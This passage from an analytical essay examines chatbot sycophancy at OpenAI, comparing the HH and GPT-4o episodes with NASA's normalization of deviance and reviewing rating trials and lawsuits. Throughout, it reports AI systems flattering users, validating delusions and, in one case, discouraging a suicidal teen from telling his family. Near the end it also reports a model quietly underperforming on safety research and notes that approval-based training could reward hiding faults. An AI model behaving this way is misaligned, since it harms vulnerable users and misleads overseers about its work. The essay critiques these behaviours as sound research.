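For judging return rates, though, the direction of cause matters less, because the rate includes lonely people's visits either way.

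### Would later ratings be different?

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually see through flattery. The three-week trial gives some evidence against this. After each of the 12 conversations, people who used the flattering AI rated it more helpful than people who used the neutral AI rated theirs, and the gap didn't shrink. They also felt better after talking to it and increasingly felt that it understood them. Kelsey Piper guessed that people liked HH's flattery in a single comparison but would tire of it in every answer. That doesn't seem to be true of this AI. It might still be true of HH, whose flattery was more blatant, and people who use ChatGPT all day may tire of flattery sooner than people who talk to an AI four times a week.

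However, participants gave each of these ratings right after a conversation, and none were asked weeks later what they thought of a particular piece of advice. The best evidence on such later judgments comes from the shoppers described earlier, whose ratings of one chatbot fell sharply once they learned what they had bought, and from Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted.

Someone who followed flattering advice and didn't apologize to a friend can't see how the friend would have responded to an apology. If the friendship cools, they can use the chatbot's account of the quarrel to conclude that the friend was unreasonable all along. They would then rate the advice as favourably as they did at first. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who had become slightly less satisfied with their social lives had no obvious reason to connect this with an AI they found helpful.

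A company could avoid relying on that connection by asking people about their lives instead of about the assistant. If it randomly assigned users to two versions and later asked how satisfied they were with their social lives, about 200 answers per version would give it a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, and 400 per version would give it about an 80% chance. These are small numbers for a chat company, but users would have to stay with the same version for weeks, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. The company would also have to choose the right question in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt understood by others, so asking only about those would have missed the change.

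People may also answer differently if they are asked to reflect, even without a delay. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. That is hard to reconcile with the low ratings for their objective version, unless people want truthfulness in general but dislike it when an assistant questions their own opinion. Most people who tried three versions still chose the flattering one, so letting people compare styles directly isn't enough to get different answers.

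Measuring users' opinions over a longer period is therefore unlikely, by itself, to stop an assistant from flattering people who ask for personal advice. A company would probably have to measure something other than what users think of the assistant.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should at least offer an opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

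Anderson and colleagues argue that rating single replies can miss effects that build up over many replies. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them, and each time the assistant gives the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is clearly wrong, but after several weeks the reassurance may have kept the user from facing the situation. They propose measuring regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals days or weeks later, using follow-up questions and established well-being questionnaires.

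At first, there would be too few such answers to train on directly. A cheaper option would be to score each reply on habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to check that these habits predict better outcomes. A company could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most direct but most expensive method would be to collect later outcomes and reward whole conversations that led to less regret.

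Anderson and colleagues respond to the obvious objection that a company would be judging what is good for its users. They reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to leave, but they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also argue that companies already make this kind of judgement in current training, by counting whatever pleases the user at the end of a turn as success.

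That last point is correct, but a well-being score is still more intrusive than a thumbs-up, which at least records the user's own opinion. The score can override that opinion, and people can reasonably disagree about what should go into it. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome. That is reasonable for most quarrels, but an assistant trained to encourage repair could seriously harm someone trying to leave a controlling partner. Regret is a better measure in this respect because users judge their own lives, but an assistant could reduce regret by recommending only cautious choices or by persuading people that things had turned out well.

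The objection is much weaker against plain honesty. An assistant can tell a poet that a haiku has the wrong number of syllables, or mention how a quarrel may look to the other person, without any theory of what makes a good life. The user still decides what to do. A company could reduce much of the flattery this way, though Naveed and Fain's results suggest that its ratings would fall unless the assistant disagreed tactfully.

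Privacy raises a similar difficulty. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little follow-up data as possible, but they also want the assistant to notice patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep. Noticing these patterns would require it to track intimate conversations over time.

Making the well-being mode optional answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic, but also limits what it can achieve. People who want to hear that they are right have little reason to turn on a mode that may disagree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their choice experiment that offering different styles is unlikely to be enough, and that preventing the harm will depend mainly on changing the models. A company could reach those users by making well-being the default, but it would then be deciding for people who hadn't asked it to.

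## Whether the company learned or grew used to the fault

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but that doesn't show whether the company now works to prevent flattery or has come to tolerate milder forms of it. Investigators faced a similar question about NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote a book about the Challenger accident and worked on the official Columbia investigation. The idea of normalization of deviance comes from her account of how NASA came to accept a known fault.

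### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, four years before the first flight, the joints opened under pressure when they should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, said leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and in 1978 he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol didn't expect serious trouble. The engineers fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims, and NASA kept the basic design.

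In March 1981 every level of NASA's flight readiness review approved the shuttle's boosters as an acceptable risk, as Vaughan recounts in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). That November, on the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed holes in the putty that protected the rings and began testing other ways to apply it. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review for the next flight. In December 1982 NASA conceded that the second ring in the joint stopped working as a backup once pressure in the motor passed 40% of its maximum, but it kept flying the shuttle.

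By July 1985 engineers had found erosion on a backup ring, which meant the first ring in that joint had failed. Even so, the review before Challenger's last flight identified no problem with the boosters, according to the Presidential Commission. The Commission concluded that as the damage mounted, NASA and Thiokol had accepted more of it. Managers overruled Thiokol engineers who had advised against launching below 53°F. On January 28, 1986, Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

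Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight. They worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the next shuttle returned safely, so the fixes seemed to work.

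In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't alarm the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with booster damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that the engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

Two features of the organization reinforced these judgments. Vaughan calls the first a culture of production. NASA always stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no room for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second was structural secrecy, in which senior reviewers relied on information from the same engineers who had judged the damage acceptable. Their reviews therefore tended to confirm that judgment,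 even though nobody hid the damage.

After Challenger, NASA strengthened its safety staff and tracked faults more carefully. Budget cuts later reduced the staff again, and a run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. Foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, and eventually a piece fatally damaged Columbia. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it was to blame.

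### Telling normalization from learning

Vaughan's account suggests three tests for normalization of deviance:

- The organization knowingly departs from a standard it has stated.
- It accepts the departure repeatedly because nothing bad has followed.
- The standard moves as a result, so the departure comes to count as normal.

NASA's handling of the O-rings meets all three conditions. The design required that hot gas never touch the rings, NASA kept flying after each safe return, and, as Vaughan says in a film by Retro Report, the agency "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

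A standard can also move because people have learned something. If a feared fault turns out to be harmless, it makes sense to relax the rule against it. But that decision should rest on more than the absence of a disaster, and reviewers should compare the fault with the original standard. NASA's reviewers started from what the previous review had accepted, so small changes added up to a large one that no one had decided to make.

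A chatbot company can do the same with a rule that sounds strict. Suppose each new version may raise the share of flattering replies by at most one percentage point over the version it replaces. If the first version flatters in 3% of replies and each of five updates uses the full allowance, the fifth flatters in 8%, even though every update passed. A fixed limit of 4% would have stopped the second update. An A/B test has the same weakness as the one-point rule, because it compares a candidate with the model users have now.

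### From GPT-5 to the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. That month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. MIT researchers also found a marked improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 responded less well to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

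Many users wanted GPT-4o back after OpenAI removed it as soon as GPT-5 came out, and Platformer reported a huge backlash. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman restored the old model for paying users within days and wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. At a dinner with reporters that month, he promised to let people use ChatGPT as they wanted, but not to the point of accidentally exploiting those in a fragile mental state (Fortune, 2025).

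In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. He said users could choose a friendly or quirky personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to employees. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and complained that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

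A company could meet such a goal without flattery. If the average weekly user opened ChatGPT two days a week, raising that to 2.1 days would be enough, and a faster or more accurate model might achieve it. But the count of daily users rises equally whether people come back for better answers or for praise. Turley's complaint was also about the model's relationship with its users, and GPT-5 had become less popular with some of them partly because it flattered them less.

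On December 1, as Google's new Gemini 3 model drew praise, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025). This may have been less dramatic than it sounds, since Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on a single goal (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

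OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said use had fallen, with only 0.1% of users still chatting with the model each day. OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that people had lost interest in GPT-4o. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI's stated reason therefore depended partly on its own decision to put the model there. The reason officials gave in private suggests more strongly that the company was correcting a fault.

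### "Better use of user signals"

Altman's December memo is the most direct evidence about whether OpenAI still wanted to train on users' approval. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes him telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters took this as a call to rely more on training data that includes users' one-click feedback. They also reported that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects.

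The quotation doesn't make clear what Altman wanted. Staff could make better use of user signals by searching complaints for faults, checking ratings against later outcomes or giving approval more weight in training. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman didn't say exactly which fixes should come first. But OpenAI had described one of the changes behind HH in almost the same words, as a way to "better incorporate user feedback".

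GPT-4o's history helps explain the appeal of training on user feedback. OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, a method staff called local user preference optimization, or LUPO. The Journal's December article, as quoted on a personal blog, reported that early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but became more popular. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a "wow" bump.

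The blog also quotes the article as saying that GPT-4o's success led engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe. This resembles how Vaughan thinks a slide begins, when a first decision seems to succeed and becomes the precedent for the next. However, the account relies on unnamed people and doesn't say when the warnings were made or who received them.

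### The case for learning

Supporters of the learning explanation can cite OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH, but how the company handled milder flattery is better evidence of what it had learned. HH's flattery was so blatant that users joked about it, and keeping HH would have been embarrassing. NASA also acted quickly on obvious dangers while it tolerated ambiguous ones.

OpenAI's openness after the rollback is stronger evidence that it learned. Willison (2025), an independent developer who had found the company's first post short on detail, welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. NASA's reviewers never had such a clear account of the O-ring problem before the Challenger disaster.

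New sycophancy tests would fill a gap, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on them had begun before HH and that staff wanted to speed it up. The tests will help only if a bad score can stop the release of a popular model. The best evidence that it can would be a candidate that won its A/B test, failed its sycophancy test and was not released. Outsiders may never hear about such a model, so it would be hard to conclude much either way from the public record. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour at least gives its employees a written rule to cite.

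GPT-5 is the strongest evidence that OpenAI learned. The company changed the default for hundreds of millions of people to a model that validated them less, and many disliked the change. A company that released only what users liked best would probably have made a different model. The outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer, but they mainly covered people in crisis, so they can't show whether it stopped praising bad haikus or taking the user's side in a quarrel. OpenAI could have fixed the dangerous cases and still grown used to the everyday ones.

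OpenAI's later efforts to make the model warmer don't necessarily show that the company failed to learn. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and if GPT-5 was needlessly cold, the complaints helped OpenAI find a fault. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. But researchers have found that training a model to be warm can make it agree with users' mistakes more often. OpenAI could check whether this happened by running the same sycophancy test on GPT-5 as first released and on each later model at its friendliest setting. If the scores were equal, OpenAI would have made the model warmer without making it more sycophantic.

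### The case for normalization

OpenAI's stated standard is the Model Spec's rule against flattery. The company's main decisions compare with the three tests as follows:

| Decision | Known departure? | Accepted because nothing bad had followed? | Did the standard move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching HH, April 2025 | Disputed, since testers were uneasy but made no formal finding | No, OpenAI relied on good test results | No, it withdrew HH within days |
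| Going back to GG, April 2025 | Yes | Partly, as GG had caused no public outcry | Probably, in practice |
| Restoring GPT-4o for subscribers, August 2025 | Yes | No, reports of harm had already appeared | Only for people who chose that model |
| Making newer models warmer, from October 2025 | Only if flattery rose too | Partly, as Altman thought the serious problems were under control | Unclear without sycophancy scores |
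| Retiring GPT-4o, February 2026 | No, this ended one | No | Back towards the stated rule |

The return to GG best fits the view that the company grew used to the fault. After HH, GG could seem like the safe option, even though the company's chief executive had criticized it. GG was more balanced than HH, but that isn't enough to meet the Model Spec. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

Even so, OpenAI may have reasoned differently from NASA. It needed a working replacement within a day, and GG was a recent version it could restore quickly. Keeping a flawed model for a week would have been an ordinary emergency measure, but it is harder to explain keeping GPT-4o as the default for more than three months that way, although training and testing a successor takes time.

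The decision to bring GPT-4o back in August doesn't fit Vaughan's pattern well, because people at OpenAI no longer thought the model was harmless. In October Altman said it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want" and promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI accepted a danger it knew about because other users valued the model so much, whereas NASA's engineers had believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

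There is a serious argument for letting users pay to keep GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer quoted in a report republished by To Vima, says that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. An adult who understands the risks could reasonably want to keep a companion like that. But user choice is a poor safeguard when the fault itself makes people want the product. The people most likely to pay for GPT-4o and select it every day included those most attached to it, and someone with a delusion has a particular reason to prefer a model that agrees with them.

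Astronauts didn't put this kind of pressure on NASA's engineers over the damaged O-rings. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to save GPT-4o. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But few people in that state would organize a petition for a less agreeable model, so a company that listens to its loudest users will hear mostly from people who want a more agreeable one.

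Altman's belief that the worst problems were under control also resembles NASA's experience with the O-rings, when each new fix seemed to have solved the problem. He may have been right, and outside tests of GPT-5 gave him some support. But GPT-5 predated the December memo, so its results couldn't rule out that later models could become more flattering again if OpenAI then gave users' approval more weight in training.

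Meta's character team took a clearer step when it stopped using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward. OpenAI's "better use" could mean something similar, but Altman's words could also mean the opposite.

OpenAI changed some of its standards publicly. In 2020 its staff debated whether to keep supplying Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to decide. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. By October 2025 it planned to allow such content in ChatGPT. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

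The Replika case supports both sides. OpenAI heeded a warning in 2021, which suggests that it didn't always ignore its staff. It then relaxed the rule after its own product had harmed people, so it can't have done so because it thought no harm had occurred. It announced the change publicly and said that it would consult outside experts on the effects. A policy that a company announces and defends is easier to challenge than a limit that shifts slightly with each release.

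### One overruled warning

The launch of HH looks like normalization because staff overruled a correct warning from testers. But careful organizations also make mistakes, so one case is weak evidence that the company had grown used to the fault.

Suppose testers raise a valid warning about each of five updates. A careful company that overrules one valid warning in ten has a 41% chance of overruling at least one of the five, while a company that has grown used to ignoring its testers and overrules half has a 97% chance. One or more overruled warnings would therefore favour the explanation that the company has grown used to ignoring its testers by only about 2.4 to 1. Two or more would favour it by about 10 to 1, because the chance of that is 8% for the careful company and 81% for the other.

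A second clear case would therefore matter much more than more detail about the first. The reported warnings about user signals might be one, if they were specific and reached the people deciding on the updates. Vaughan also cautions that earlier signs of danger look clearer after an accident than they did before it, and that people tend to forget the mistakes a reform has prevented.

On this evidence, the HH launch was probably an ordinary error made under commercial pressure, while the long use of GPT-4o afterwards came closer to normalization. The evidence for a steady decline across the industry is weaker, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear increase in sycophancy since 2024. OpenAI eventually retired the model, whereas NASA's managers did not ground the shuttle to fix the O-rings until after Challenger.

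The pressures that Vaughan describes still exist. NASA's reforms weakened when schedules tightened and flights kept succeeding. Only about five months after OpenAI promised to put behaviour ahead of good A/B results, Turley complained that the safer model wasn't connecting. A promise made after an incident is easiest to keep while people remember the incident, so a better test would be how OpenAI treats a popular but slightly flattering model in a year without an incident.

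### What lawsuits and reporters added

Ratings can't reveal harm to a user who never stops valuing the conversation. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The lawsuit drew attention to a fault that a user in his position was very unlikely to report and that tests of single replies would miss.

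Reporters also gathered cases that user ratings would not have captured. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. Neither count shows how common such crises are. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for much of that time, so it would appear in many of the cases even if it were no more harmful than other models.

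The press coverage also helped outsiders check OpenAI's account of the HH launch. Without that coverage, they wouldn't know that the safer model's popularity had become a concern by October.

Lawsuits also make harm expensive for a company even when its ratings are good. By February 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 cases involving ChatGPT users, and lawyers for the plaintiffs credited the lawsuits with pushing OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. The judge's decision came after OpenAI had announced the retirement, so it can't have prompted it. But the earlier lawsuits may have contributed, since OpenAI officials gave the model's potential for harm as one of their reasons for retiring it.

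In October 2026 eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on the same day, months after Florida had sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they weren't. They also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

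The evidence about HH fits a mistake in training and a bad launch decision, and it doesn't support the charge of deliberate manipulation. Vaughan started with a similar suspicion about NASA and gave it up when she read the records. Her work also suggests that looking mainly for people to blame is dangerous. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, but it left the budget and schedule pressures in place, and the pattern returned. If OpenAI responded to the lawsuits only by adding crisis lines and replacing a few executives, it could leave the rewards for flattery untouched. A large penalty could do more, because it would also change the commercial pressures.

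The courts are a slow warning system, though, and hear only the worst cases. Users complained about HH within a day. Raine's parents sued four months after his death, and the eight states filed their suits about 18 months after the HH launch. By then OpenAI had replaced and retired GPT-4o. Nobody is likely to sue because an assistant praised a weak business plan, so lawsuits do little about mild flattery, however many people it affects.

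### Faults that users cannot see

Users, reporters and lawyers can respond only to faults they know about. A user who asks for a summary of a long report may never learn that the assistant skipped half of it. The simulated travellers whom a chatbot talked out of booking couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had sometimes done poor work on safety research without saying so. Collecting more user ratings wouldn't expose faults like these, and training a model on user approval could reward it for hiding them.

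To find such faults, someone has to compare the reply with the work behind it. A company can plant errors in a document to see whether the assistant mentions them, inspect the record of the tools it used, or have a second person repeat part of the task. These checks take more work than counting ratings, and they seem least necessary when the ratings are good.

Gradual changes in a company's own standards can be just as hard to see from inside. Vaughan notes that newcomers who question a practice often accept it once they learn that this is how things are done. She recommends that organizations bring in outside sociologists and anthropologists to study their culture, and replace them every year before they get used to it too. A chatbot company could do something simpler and have outsiders run the same sycophancy test on every release, comparing the scores with a fixed limit rather than with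 the previous version's score.
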